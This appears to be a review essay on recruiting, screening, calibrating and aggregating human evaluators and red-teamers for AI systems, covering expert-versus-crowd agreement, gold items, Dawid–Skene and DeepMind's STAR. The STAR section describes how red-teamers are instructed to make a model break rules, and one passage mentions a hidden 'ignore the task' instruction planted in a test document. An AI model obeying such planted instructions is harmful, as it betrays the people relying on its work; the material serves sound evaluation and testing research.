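A developer that needs many more evaluators will usually have to hire people who know less about the subject. Few researchers have tested whether these people's judgements are worse by having specialists and general workers rate the same material. The most detailed comparison concerns empathy.

### Three experts and a crowd

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, studied 200 text conversations in which one person described a personal problem and another tried to help. They drew 50 from each of four collections, which together came with 21 rating questions, such as how far the reply validated the other person's emotions. Three communication experts gave 3,150 ratings. Workers from online platforms gave 2,844, with between one and 11 workers rating each conversation.

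Kumar and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises a gap of four points much more than a gap of one. The median kappa across the 21 questions was 0.58 between pairs of experts and 0.33 between general workers and experts, with the latter ranging from 0.1 to 0.63. The paper is inconsistent about the figures for general workers. Its table includes a value of 0.70, and its discussion gives the median as 0.20. The median of 0.33 is probably right, because it matches the 21 values in the table.

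The general workers also gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In one conversation the supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treats a personal trouble as something that happens to everyone. One general worker agreed, but three others thought the reply validated the person's emotions, encouraged them to say more, or showed understanding.

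In 48 percent of the conversations that the experts found dismissive, at least one general worker credited the reply with validation or understanding. No two experts ever disagreed in this way. The comparison is slightly unfair to the general workers, because some conversations had more of them than experts, and a larger group is more likely to include one unusual reading.

The three experts were also unusually close. All are authors of the paper, and one trained with another. Their agreement may partly reflect a shared education, and experts from elsewhere might have agreed with them less. But they had only a brief introduction to the questions, and Kumar and colleagues expect they would have agreed more after the usual rounds of practice.

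### Why a bigger crowd would keep the bias

Averaging ratings from more workers reduces their independent errors but not a bias they share. For example, if general workers rate replies half a point higher than experts on average, and each worker is also typically off by one point at random, a single worker's rating will typically differ from the experts' by 1.12 points. The average of 25 workers will typically differ by 0.54 points, and the average of 1,000 will still differ by 0.50.

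Kumar and colleagues found that even the crowd's average agreed with the experts less than the experts agreed with each other. But in their example dataset, only three general workers rated a typical conversation. Their data therefore can't show how closely the average of a crowd of 100 would match the experts, and the calculation is the better argument.

If the bias were the same for every reply, a developer could have experts rate a sample, measure the difference and subtract it. This could matter a lot, because the weighted kappa counts a constant difference as disagreement. When two sets of ratings are equally spread out, it equals

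κ = 2r/(2 + d²)

where r is the correlation between them and d is the difference between their averages, in standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.58 and a difference of one standard deviation, kappa is only 0.39, even though subtracting the difference would bring it back to 0.58.

However, the examples suggest that the bias was not constant. The general workers seem to have been most generous towards bad replies, which makes bad and good replies look more alike. Subtracting half a point from every score would not restore the difference.

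Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the experts more closely than the general workers did. Its median kappa with the experts was 0.60, about the same as between two experts. The comparison was not equal, because Gemini was given three examples with expert scores for each collection, but a developer that is short of experts should also consider using a model.

### The people who wanted support

Agreement with experts is a good measure only if the experts are right. For nine of the questions, Kumar and colleagues also had ratings from the people who had shared their problems. On six of the nine, the general workers agreed more closely with those people than the experts did, with a median kappa of 0.33 compared with 0.11.

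One of these questions was whether a reply would make the person feel understood, and that person is surely the best judge of that. A developer that wants to know how users will react to a chatbot may therefore learn more from general workers than from professors of communication. Kumar and colleagues caution that both groups may have inflated their ratings out of politeness, which would make them look more alike than they are. A harmful reply can also make a user feel understood, so the developer may still need experts to judge whether the reply was good for the user.

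### Experts who disagree

Hiring experts does not guarantee that evaluators will agree. In *Evaluating Large Language Models (LLMs) in Financial NLP* (Mohsin, 2025), five "expert annotators" rated AI systems' answers about the annual reports of seven large American technology companies. For each of 21 reports, five systems answered ten questions on topics such as the company's competitive position. The annotators rated the answers from 1 to 5 for relevance, completeness, clarity, conciseness and factual accuracy.

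Mohsin calculated Krippendorff's alpha separately for each system and each criterion. The 25 values ranged from −0.071 to 0.125 and averaged about 0.04. Five were negative, which means agreement was worse than chance.

These experts' scores were nearly unrelated. Almost all of their published averages are multiples of 1/21, as they would be if each annotator had given one score per report instead of one per answer. With only 21 items, an alpha slightly below zero can easily arise by chance when true agreement is close to zero, so it doesn't show that the experts held opposite standards. By the Spearman–Brown formula, if one rater's reliability is 0.04, reaching 0.77 takes about 80 raters.

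However, all five experts gave Gemini the lowest average score for conciseness among the five systems, and all five gave DeepSeek the highest or joint highest. The alphas don't reflect this agreement because Mohsin calculated them separately for each system. People who disagree about which of Gemini's answers are too long may still agree that Gemini is long-winded, and that may be enough for a developer choosing between systems that differ this clearly.

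Mohsin's account of the scoring does not describe the annotators' qualifications, so they may have been less expert than the label suggests. The annotators in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) were three language technology researchers and six people working in the IT industry, with 6.4 years of experience on average. They scored business proposals that AI systems had generated from patents, on criteria such as technical validity, market size and innovativeness.

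About three months later, the experts scored some of the proposals again. Only 37.5 percent of the scores were unchanged, while 25 percent fell by a point and 37.5 percent rose by a point. Lin and colleagues don't give the number of scores, but the percentages match three, two and three out of eight. If there were only eight, the true share of stable scores could be from about 9 to 76 percent. Even so, a developer that collects each expert's opinion only once can't tell how stable it is.

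Lin and colleagues also asked the experts to write down the standards they applied, and adjusted a small language model to imitate each expert's scores. Giving the model an expert's written standards as well as their background, rather than the background alone, made the imitation less accurate for seven of the nine experts. Lin and colleagues conclude that expert judgement is partly tacit, meaning experts can't fully put it into words.

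If that is right, a developer can't turn general workers into experts just by giving them the experts' rules. But the experts wrote their rules after scoring, and may have described how they thought they should judge rather than how they did. A small model may also be worse than a person at following written standards.

### Physicians and other professionals

OpenAI's HealthBench tests how well AI models answer health questions. To check its grading, physicians decided whether answers met particular criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these decisions by 186 physicians. Usually two physicians checked the same answer against the same criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5 percent of cases.

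The physicians agreed on more than three-quarters of cases, but chance alone would produce agreement on about 65 percent, because they judged the criterion met 77 percent of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is a little under 0.4. HealthBench uses a different calculation and reports agreement of 55 to 75 percent, both between physicians and between physicians and the AI grader.

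Physicians also disagree in their ordinary work. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists reading breast biopsies agreed in 75.3 percent of cases overall, but in only 48 percent of cases with borderline abnormalities.

Very little of the disagreement in HealthBench came from some physicians being stricter than others. Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4 percent of the variance in their decisions, and removing the votes of seven outliers reduced the share of disputed cases by only 0.06 percentage points. Nearly 200 physicians can therefore apply much the same level of strictness, which is encouraging for a developer that wants to expand a pool of specialists. The developer would also gain little by finding and dismissing harsh graders.

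Differences between criteria accounted for another 15.8 percent of the variance. Borgohain and Mariathas treat the remaining 81.8 percent as case-specific inconsistency. That overstates the inconsistency, because their calculation does not separate out the quality of the answers. Part of the remaining variance reflects whether each answer actually met the criterion, which is what the physicians were supposed to detect.

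Physicians also find some AI models harder to score than others. Zheng and colleagues had two separate groups of physicians score the same answers to 250 of their Chinese medical cases, using the rubrics for those cases. The groups agreed poorly on about 6 percent of cases for the three models with the best agreement, but on about 28 percent for Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Many of the difficult answers were plausible but left something implicit, such as when a patient should seek emergency care. Physicians may disagree about whether an implied warning is enough. When a developer compares two models, one score may therefore be fairly reliable and the other much less so.

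Evaluators seem to agree less on broad questions than on narrow ones. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) compares medical consultations by physicians and two AI systems. Two actors each played the patient in the same ten scenarios, and the researchers compared the resulting rankings using Kendall's tau-b, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Values ranged from 0.545 to 0.915 for criteria written for the particular scenario. Agreement varied more on general questions and was poor on whether the doctor had explained things clearly or addressed the patient's concerns. Each actor had a separate consultation, so some of the disagreement may reflect real differences between consultations.

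OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) extends this sort of testing to 44 occupations. Professionals compared finished work by AI models and by people in the same occupation, without labels showing who produced it. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

OpenAI required the task writers to have at least four years' experience in the occupation and a record of recognition, promotion and management. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. On average they had 14 years of experience. OpenAI then recruited additional experts from the same occupations as graders.

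Two graders agreed 71 percent of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them 66 percent of the time. If the graders had to choose the better of two pieces, they would agree half the time by chance, so 71 percent corresponds to a kappa of 0.42. The graders may sometimes have recognised AI work, because the models had recognisable habits and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. Graders who disliked AI work could then have both marked it down, which would have raised their agreement.

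A 71 percent agreement rate could reflect either mistakes by the graders or differences in taste. If one piece was better and the graders made independent mistakes, each of them picked it about 82 percent of the time, and a majority of three would be right about 92 percent of the time. But graders would also agree 71 percent of the time if neither piece was better and 82 percent of the profession preferred one of them. In that case, the graders in the minority haven't made a mistake, and hiring better graders wouldn't help.

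### Whether disagreement is error

Developers often treat disagreement as error and remove it by averaging or voting. Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty challenged this in 2015 with CrowdTruth, an approach to collecting judgements from crowds, arguing that disagreement can reflect meaningful differences in interpretation. In 2022, Aida Mostafazadeh Davani and two colleagues added that a majority vote can erase important differences between raters. Lin and colleagues extend both arguments to experts, who they think may apply different but equally reasonable standards.

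The case for expert evaluators is strongest when a minority knows something that the majority doesn't. Suppose 10 percent of a pool recognise a phrase as an insult. A random panel of five will include at least one of these people 41 percent of the time, but they will be a majority of the panel less than 1 percent of the time. A developer who goes by majority vote will therefore almost always record the phrase as harmless, even with a larger panel.

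If the developer keeps the individual ratings and some information about the raters, it can see who objected. Researchers built the DICES dataset for this kind of analysis by having people from different backgrounds rate the safety of the same chatbot conversations.

Careless rating can produce the same numbers as real disagreement. If one rater in ten clicks at random, even a harmless phrase will attract a few objections. Kumar and colleagues cite Aroyo and Welty's own article for the claim that people doing small online tasks tend not to read complicated guidelines. A developer that treats every objection as a perspective will therefore keep many careless ratings.

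When Lin and colleagues' experts scored the same items again, they changed more than half of their scores. This is a problem for the argument that experts disagree because their perspectives differ, since a real difference in perspective should persist when they score again. Some experts surely do hold different standards, but if people often differ by a point from their own earlier scores, part of the difference between two experts must come from that inconsistency.

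HealthBench provides a partial test of the two views. Physicians had separately labelled some of the questions by whether the uncertainty came from missing information or ambiguous wording in the user's question, or from the medical evidence itself. Borgohain and Mariathas found that uncertain medical evidence made no difference to disagreement, but missing information or ambiguous wording multiplied the odds of it by 2.55, which would raise a disagreement rate of 20 percent to about 39 percent.

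Physicians disagreed no more when medicine left room for honest differences of opinion, which favours the view that disagreement often comes from faults in the test. But missing information and ambiguous wording explained only about 3 percent of the variance, so correcting every badly written question would leave most of the disagreement in place.

### What five raters agree on

Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, collected a large set of judgements from general workers. All three work for Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. Their dataset, UPHELD, consists of conversations that professional scriptwriters wrote about everyday matters such as choosing a car or fixing a printer. At each turn, an AI model wrote an alternative to the scriptwriter's next line. Five freelance annotators then scored how similar the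 two lines were in content and in style, and whether the AI's line was a reasonable reply.

All five annotators agreed on about a quarter of the items, and their average kappa was 0.33. Even if each annotator independently gave an item's usual score 76 percent of the time, all five would give it only a quarter of the time. HealthBench's physicians look far more consistent partly because each case usually had only two of them. If all cases were equally difficult, five such physicians would be unanimous on about half of them.

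Subasic and colleagues interpret disagreement as a sign that an item is difficult, and point out that an AI judge also did worse on the disputed items. On a five-point scale, its agreement with the annotators' most common score was 0.63 when all five annotators agreed, 0.38 when three or four did, and 0.34 when only two did. However, if the annotators were confused, their most common score is a poor target, and the AI judge's agreement with it would have been lower even if the items weren't difficult.

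Carelessness was probably not the main cause. The researchers included some reworded versions of the scriptwriter's own line and some random lines. The annotators rated the reworded lines highest and the random ones lowest, and they agreed with each other most on these items, which people who were not paying attention would not have done.

The instructions are a more likely cause. One guideline for similarity of content was that the AI's line should contain all the information in the scriptwriter's. But annotators were to give a wordier or more detailed line no more than 3 out of 5, even if it was relevant and contained all the information. They were also to give an incoherent line a 3 for content. An annotator who forgot these rules might give 5 to a long, helpful answer and 1 to a garbled one, and those scores would look like a difference in point of view.

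Subasic and colleagues had already found some problems of this kind. In a pilot study, participants found a five-point scale for style confusing, so the researchers reduced it to three levels. People also struggled to say which of two reasonable replies was more reasonable, so the researchers replaced that comparison with a yes-or-no question. Both changes assume that some disagreement comes from the question rather than the people answering it, which fits poorly with treating the remaining disagreement as a measure of difficulty.

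Keeping individual ratings costs almost nothing, so a developer doesn't have to settle the dispute in advance. It can show annotators some of the disputed items again a few weeks later and ask them to explain their scores. If the same people give the same scores and their reasons make sense, the developer should hesitate to let a majority vote override them.

### Tasks that general workers can do

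General workers matched experts on four of Kumar and colleagues' 21 questions, agreeing with the experts' median rating at least as well as the experts typically agreed with each other. The first four rows below show these questions, and the next four show questions on which general workers did worse.

| Question about the reply | Kappa between experts (median pair) | Kappa between general workers and experts |
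|---|---|---|
| Is it on topic? | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Is it easy to understand? | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Does it express warmth or concern? | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Does it show an understanding of the person's feelings? | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Does it try to explore the person's experiences? | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Does it offer practical advice? | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| Would it make the person feel understood? | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Does it dismiss the person's emotions? | 0.49 | 0.12 |

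The comparison makes the general workers look slightly better than they are, because the median of three experts varies less than one expert's opinion. The experts also agreed so little with each other on two of the first four questions that matching them was easy.

General workers seem to do best on what any reader would notice, such as whether a reply is warm or off topic. They do worse when specialists use an ordinary word in a stricter sense, as the experts did with "dismiss". Practical advice is an exception, because anybody should be able to spot it and the experts agreed about it very well, but the general workers' kappa was only 0.34. Developers can't tell just by reading a question whether it is safe to give to general workers, so they should have both groups rate a small sample first.

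Training may also explain some of the good results. The questions about warmth, understanding and exploring come from a collection whose workers had up to an hour of training, with feedback on 100 practice ratings. Kumar and colleagues conclude that training does not close the gap with experts, citing the question about exploring. But both columns average 0.53 across the three questions, so there was no gap overall. This isn't a proper test of training, because the other collections used different questions and conversations.

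In medicine, the studies of HealthBench and the Chinese cases compare physicians with one another and with AI judges, but not with laypeople. A layperson is unlikely to notice a wrong dose but could probably check whether an answer tells the patient to call an ambulance. Many rubrics mix both kinds of criterion. A developer could save physicians' time by giving them only the criteria that need medical knowledge and leaving the rest to laypeople, but it would first have to test whether laypeople's decisions on those criteria match physicians'.

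Very few studies vary the size of the pool. Kumar and colleagues' crowds differed in their questions, scales and training, so comparing them can't show what happens when a single pool grows. HealthBench's 186 physicians show that a large group can judge with consistent strictness, but they don't show whether the last to join were as good as the first.

Researchers could test this directly by recruiting general workers in several waves, lowering the entry standard each time, and having every wave rate some of the same items. Comparing each wave with experts would show at what point the ratings got worse. UPHELD may already contain some of the evidence. Each annotator judged at most 2,000 items and the dataset has about 153,600 sets of scores, so at least 77 people must have taken part. If Subasic and colleagues know when each annotator started, they could check whether those who joined later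 agreed less with the rest.

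## Selection, training and calibration methods under test

A developer that can't hire enough experts may still find good evaluators among general workers. It can test applicants, train those who pass, check their work as it comes in, and give more weight to the better evaluators' answers. Researchers have tried all of these methods on evaluators, but they have done much less to test ways of improving red-teamers' work.

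### Staged qualification

In staged qualification, applicants must pass each check before moving on to the next. Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022), in *A Needle in a Haystack*, used this method to find MTurk workers who could judge machine-written summaries of documents.

The researchers started with 200 workers registered in the United States who had completed more than 1,000 tasks, with at least 99 percent approved. Each worker studied some examples, restated the instructions in their own words, and answered six yes-or-no questions about each of three summaries. The last document contained a hidden instruction to ignore the task and choose particular answers, and 62 workers missed it. Only 26 matched the researchers' answers closely enough to pass.

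Those 26 could then do ten longer tasks, about an hour's work. Nineteen started and 12 finished, so 6 percent of the original 200 got through both stages. The second stage tested only persistence, so one of the 12 qualified despite usually submitting scores before a person could have finished reading the document. Leaving that worker out raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.40 to 0.45.

The researchers then asked the 12 workers to do a new task, comparing summaries with a reference summary. Eight completed it, with an alpha of 0.53. A group of 276 workers who had not been through the two stages reached only 0.08 on the same task. They had also met the 99 percent approval requirement, so a good approval record is a poor guide to ability at this sort of work. Taking the median of five of these workers raised alpha to 0.19, while the Spearman–Brown formula would predict about 0.30.

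Location requirements are also easy to evade. Naderi and Cutler (2025), in *Ensuring Reliable Participation in Subjective Video Quality Tests Across Platforms*, monitored 1,834 MTurk workers who were supposedly in the United States. At least once over six months, 68 percent used a remote-desktop connection, which lets a person abroad work through an American computer. On Prolific, 3 percent of 3,180 people did.

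The workers who passed Zhang and colleagues' stages agreed with each other, but there is no good evidence that they were right. On a sample of 50 questions, their scores had a correlation of 0.03 with those of experts, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.61 to 0.65. That interval is about as wide as one based on ten data points, and it is consistent with anything from strong disagreement to fairly good agreement. The scores from GPT-4, a 2023 model, had a correlation of 0.83 with those of the experts.

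The whole process cost $514, or about $43 for each worker who passed both stages. It was cheap partly because the first test paid $1 for roughly half an hour. If the first test had paid $7.50 an hour, as the second stage did, each qualified worker would have cost about $107. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) describes a fairer arrangement, in which 230 people took a qualification test and 50 went on to the main task. Test-takers earned an average of £9.58 an hour whether or not they passed.

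A developer can also let everybody work and remove the unreliable people afterwards. MACE, a statistical model, estimates each rater's competence from everyone's answers. When Zhang and colleagues applied it to the 276 unscreened workers with a strict threshold, alpha rose to 0.75, but only 7.6 percent of the workers remained and 12 of the 30 tasks had no ratings left. *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?* (2026) describes repeated filtering with MACE that brought alpha to 0.68. MACE tends to give low scores to people who disagree with the rest, so removing low scorers will nearly always raise alpha. The rise is therefore not evidence that the remaining raters are more accurate.

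### The same test with weaker applicants

A qualification test may also become less effective as a developer recruits more widely. Suppose the test has 20 items and a pass mark of 18. A strong rater who answers 95 percent of items correctly has about a 92 percent chance of passing, while a weak rater who answers 80 percent correctly has about a 21 percent chance.

| Applicants | Strong raters who pass | Weak raters who pass | Strong share of those who pass |
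|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, half of them strong | 462 | 103 | 82% |
| 1,000, a tenth of them strong | 92 | 185 | 33% |

In the second case, two-thirds of the people who pass are weak, although the test and pass mark are the same. A developer could easily move from the first case to the second by recruiting experienced raters and then advertising to the general public. The pass rate would fall from 57 to 28 percent, and the developer might take the drop as a sign that standards were being maintained.

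In the second case, requiring a perfect score would raise the share of strong applicants among those who pass to 78 percent, but it would reject 64 percent of the strong applicants. A 60-item test with a pass mark of 54 would reach the same 78 percent while rejecting only 3 percent of strong applicants.

The drawback of the longer test is that all 1,000 people have to take it. The developer could instead give a second 20-item test only to those who pass the first. The strong share would then be 69 percent, with only 28 percent more testing than the first test alone requires. This assumes that the second test uses new items and that nobody has shared the answers.

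### Calibration rounds

People who pass a test may still apply different standards to cases that it didn't cover. A full calibration round deals with this in five steps:

1. The raters score the same small set of outputs alone.
2. The organiser compares their scores and picks out the largest differences.
3. The raters explain those scores to each other.
4. The organiser revises the rubric wherever people had read it differently.
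5. The raters score a fresh set of outputs alone.

For example, two raters may disagree about whether a medical answer "gives safety advice". One accepts "see a doctor if you are worried", while the other wants the answer to list particular symptoms. Once they discover this difference, the organiser can write the stricter or looser reading into the rubric. The last step needs fresh outputs because the raters will remember the scores they agreed on for the old ones.

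Research teams often use a shorter version. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), two raters score ten responses from 0 to 3 and discuss any difference of two points or more. In *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026), three contractors each scored five sessions with a voice assistant and then met with a moderator. They agreed on how to interpret ambiguous parts of the rubric but did not change its wording, and someone took informal notes. That may be enough for three people who stay until the end, but in a growing pool, the next 30 raters would receive the original rubric without having heard the discussion that explained it.

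A small calibration set also can't show whether the calibration round worked. In *Machine interpreting competitiveness* (2026), two trained raters scored the language quality of five interpretations and reached an intraclass correlation of 0.93. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.27 to 0.99, so their true reliability might have been anywhere from poor to excellent. They then rated the remaining outputs.

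*Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026) has better evidence, because seven reviewers each made about 400 judgements per round over two rounds, and the researchers compared the judgements with a gold standard.

| Reviewer | First round | Second round | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.2% | 82.8% | +1.6 |
| 2 | 76.6% | 80.2% | +3.6 |
| 3 | 72.7% | 78.7% | +6.0 |
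| 4 | 75.6% | 76.4% | +0.8 |
| 5 | 70.8% | 78.6% | +7.8 |
| 6 | 68.3% | 76.1% | +7.8 |
| 7 | 69.9% | 69.0% | −0.9 |

The researchers concluded that calibration had worked because six reviewers improved, but they had dropped the seventh, who was the only one who didn't. With 400 judgements per round, chance alone would typically move a reviewer's score by about three points, so only the three largest gains are clearly more than luck. The study also had no control group, and the second round may have been easier.

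The sixth reviewer started below the seventh and ended seven points higher. If the researchers had dismissed the worst performer after one round, they would have lost the faster learner of the two. A developer short of raters should therefore give people feedback and a second test before letting them go.

Calibration can also wear off. The experts in Lin and colleagues' study changed most of their scores after three months, even without new instructions. In *Help Me Write a Story* (2025), the researchers checked each annotator's agreement and speed after every batch, looked more closely at anyone whose results were unusual, and had other people redo about 360 responses. These checks can catch a rater who moves away from the group, but if all the raters gradually become more lenient together, their agreement will stay the same. To detect that, a developer can mix in outputs that the group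 scored weeks earlier and see whether the scores have changed.

### Whether agreement makes ratings more accurate

In a calibration meeting, raters may learn to recognise good answers, or they may just learn what the most senior person in the room thinks. Agreement rises in both cases, so the developer can only tell the difference by comparing the raters' scores with something from outside the group, such as expert judgements or what happened to the user.

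The clearest experiments on rubric wording used AI judges instead of people. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested whether rewriting a rubric for clarity, without looking at human scores, would improve the judges' ratings. Overall, the judges agreed more with each other but no more with people. Even the gain in agreement among judges was too small to count by the researchers' own standard on one dataset and undetectable on another.

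Adding examples seems to work better. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) reports that when researchers added context and sample essays to a detailed essay-scoring rubric, GPT's agreement with human raters always improved, usually by a statistically significant amount. The results likely differ because a scored essay adds information about how people apply the rubric, while clearer wording may only make it easier for everyone to misread it the same way.

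A definition can also change what raters think they are measuring. In *The Model as One Rater Among Several* (2026), AI models placed political parties on a 21-point scale, first without definitions and then with a rubric. One model moved the Israeli party Likud from +4 to −3 on liberal democracy because it had at first treated holding elections as sufficient. The models agreed more once they had the rubric, which could mean that they became more accurate or that they all followed the direction it suggested. A developer could run the same two rounds with human raters. If scores move a lot, the developer should check that the rubric describes what it wants to measure.

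### Gold items and how they leak

Once the main work has begun, a developer can check workers' accuracy with gold items, which have known answers. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb that the number of gold items should be the square root of the number of labels a worker provides. A worker who labels 400 outputs would get 20 gold items. That is enough to catch someone who clicks at random, but too few to rank careful raters, because a rater with a true accuracy of 80 percent will often score anywhere from 70 to 90 percent.

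Gold items leak faster in a large pool. Suppose a developer has 50 gold items and gives 20 to each rater. With 50 raters, an average of 20 people see each gold item, but with 1,000 raters, 400 do. If only three people see each ordinary output, raters who compare notes will soon notice which items many of them have seen.

Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, built a browser plug-in that pooled information from workers to detect gold items. It worked because a set of gold items is always limited in size. In their experiment, workers spent more time on the items the plug-in flagged but did not neglect the others, so their overall work quality improved. Developers can't rely on this result, because people who install such a tool to cheat may behave differently from those who try it in an experiment.

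Workers can also pass gold items without sharing anything. Naderi and Cutler asked people which of two videos looked better. In their gold items the worse video had also been the smaller file, so a worker could answer correctly by checking file sizes. The researchers gave several versions of the test to 26 workers whose earlier ratings looked suspicious. Fifteen passed the versions with swapped videos or renamed files, but failed when the worse video was the larger file.

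The effect on the results was large. The researchers included some compressed videos that should look the same as the originals, and workers scored the difference from −3 ("much worse") to +3 ("much better").

| Gold items used to screen workers | Average score for the compressed videos |
|---|---|
| None | −1.60 |
| Original set | −1.92 |
| New set, with misleading file sizes | −0.09 |

The original gold items made the results less accurate than using none. They let through workers who judged by file size and screened out some honest workers who had made mistakes. The new items screened out 38.8 percent of submissions, and the remaining workers gave nearly the right answer.

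AI evaluations could have the same weakness if, for example, every harmful gold item is short and crude, or every false answer lacks a source. Developers can make new gold items by altering ordinary outputs, such as by changing the dose in a correct medical answer. Someone then has to check that the altered answer is wrong and looks like the others.

### Overlap and adjudication

A developer can use gold items only where the right answer is known. Elsewhere, it can have more than one person rate some of the outputs and compare their ratings. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, at least one person labelled each of 1,200 outputs, and a second person labelled about 40 percent of them. This took much less labelling than having two people label every output.

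Each rater has to share enough items with other raters for their agreement to be checked. *Auto-Features* (2026) used an AI model's answers to check 44 annotators who had matched phrases in car advertisements to lists of features. The researchers had decided in advance to flag anyone who agreed poorly with both the model and other annotators, but this rule flagged nobody because too few people had worked on the same items. A person then read the work of two annotators who disagreed with the model alone and found that both had misunderstood the task, with "Alarm", for example, linked to a power socket and a steering wheel. The researchers removed both annotators.

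The researchers replaced those two annotators' records with the model's answers, and agreement between people and the model rose from 0.687 to 0.693. The substitution was almost certain to raise that figure, so the human review, rather than this increase, justified the removals. Agreement between the human annotators did not change.

When raters disagree about the same output, the developer has to settle on one answer or keep both. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) lists several ways to settle on one besides a majority vote, including manual tie-breaking, where a person looks only at outputs that have no majority, and manual curation, where a person inspects and corrects the outputs. In *Ask or Answer* (2026), three doctoral students rated health advice independently and then discussed the largest disagreements with a specialist. This uses little of the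 specialist's time, but the specialist will never see a mistake that all three students make.

### The Dawid–Skene model

Majority voting gives a careless rater as much influence as a careful one. A model that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 estimates each rater's accuracy, even without gold items. It first estimates the right answers from the raters' votes, then estimates each rater's accuracy by comparing their votes with those answers. It repeats both steps, giving more weight to the more accurate raters, until the estimates settle.

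Suppose three raters judge ten outputs:

| Outputs | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | safe | harmful | safe | safe |
| 4 to 6 | harmful | harmful | safe | harmful |
| 7 to 9 | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| 10 | harmful | safe | safe | safe |

The majority vote on each output is the first estimate of the right answer. A matches the majority on nine of the ten outputs, and B and C match it on seven each, so their estimated accuracies are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7.

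The model now recalculates the answers. A rater with accuracy p multiplies the odds of the answer they chose by p/(1 − p). For output 10, A's vote multiplies the odds of "harmful" by 0.9/0.1, or 9. B and C's votes each multiply the odds of "safe" by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, which gives a combined factor of about 5.4. The odds are therefore 9 to 5.4 in favour of "harmful", so the answer to output 10 changes to "harmful".

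In the next round, A is right on all ten outputs, and B and C on six each. None of the other answers change, so the process stops. The full model uses probabilities instead of firm answers and estimates separate error rates for each category, since a rater may be good at recognising safe outputs and bad at recognising harmful ones. The example still shows how easily the method can become overconfident, because it estimates from just ten outputs that A never makes mistakes.

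Dawid–Skene usually combines labels at least as well as simpler methods. *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4* (2024) cites a survey of 17 methods that found it generally reliable. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports a simulation with 12 raters of mixed ability and three votes per item. Dawid–Skene recovered 88.7 percent of the true labels, and majority voting recovered 85.4 percent. When the raters' error rates differed between categories, the gap was wider, at 88.1 percent versus 79.4 percent. Safety ratings may resemble this second case, since people who rarely see a harmful output may be more likely to miss one than to raise a false alarm.

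The model assumes that raters make their mistakes independently, as *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) explains. It fails if most of them share an error. Suppose five people judge ten outputs. Four outputs contain an insult that only one person recognises, and all five people call the other six outputs safe. The majority will call all ten safe, so the model will give the four people who missed the insult an accuracy of 100 percent and the one who noticed it 60 percent. More rounds won't help, because they build on the first, wrong estimate.

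*A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) calls this way of measuring reliability "a popularity contest for labels". It can do more damage than majority voting if the developer uses the estimated accuracies to decide whom to keep, because the developer would first drop the only person who understood the insult.

### STAR

Google DeepMind designed STAR to improve both red-teaming and the judging of its results. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in which 225 red-teamers had 8,360 conversations with one of the company's models, and 286 people judged them. Many participants did both jobs, but never on the same conversation. Participants were paid for their time, so they had no financial reason to rush.

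The first part of the method is parameterised instructions. For each conversation, a program fills in a template that specifies which rule to break, how aggressive to be and what kind of user to imitate. For hate speech and stereotypes, it also picks a group to target, such as women of a particular race. The red-teamer chooses the topic. A manager can then spread hundreds of people across the area to be tested without briefing each one separately.

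STAR's instructions did steer people, spreading attacks fairly evenly over the chosen groups except where the organisers recruited too few people. But the instructions do not seem to have made the testing broader. Weidinger and colleagues sorted conversations from STAR, Anthropic's early crowd work and the 2023 DEF CON event into 20 themes. The three most common themes made up 56 percent of STAR's conversations, 52 percent of Anthropic's and 43 percent of DEF CON's. This is unsurprising, because STAR targeted particular harms. The method's proven benefit is therefore control over what people test.

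Random combinations can also reveal faults that a list of single groups would miss. The model was no more likely to produce stereotypes about one race or gender than another, but it was more likely to produce them about some groups of non-white women than about white men. Each added parameter gives the red-teamer more to keep in mind, and requires more conversations if the developer wants to study the combinations. Weidinger and colleagues stopped at five parameters and warn that such detailed instructions may make it hard for specialists to use their expertise.

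The second part is demographic matching, in which people from the targeted group judge the conversation. For hate speech, they said the model had broken the rule in 50 percent of cases, compared with 41 percent for people outside the group. For stereotypes, the figures were 44 and 41 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. The paper gives the combined figure for outsiders as 30 percent in one place and 39 percent in another. Neither is consistent with 41 percent for each rule, so the hate speech result is the safest to rely on.

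Matching red-teamers to the group targeted made no significant difference to their success. Members of each group carried out half of the attacks on it, and they succeeded about as often as outsiders did. A developer with few people from a particular group should therefore probably prioritize having them judge conversations, and let others do more of the attacking.

The third part is arbitration. Two people rate each conversation on a four-point scale and write down their reasons. If their ratings differ by at least two points, a third person reads both sets of reasons and gives their own rating. The developer keeps all three ratings and the reasons for them.

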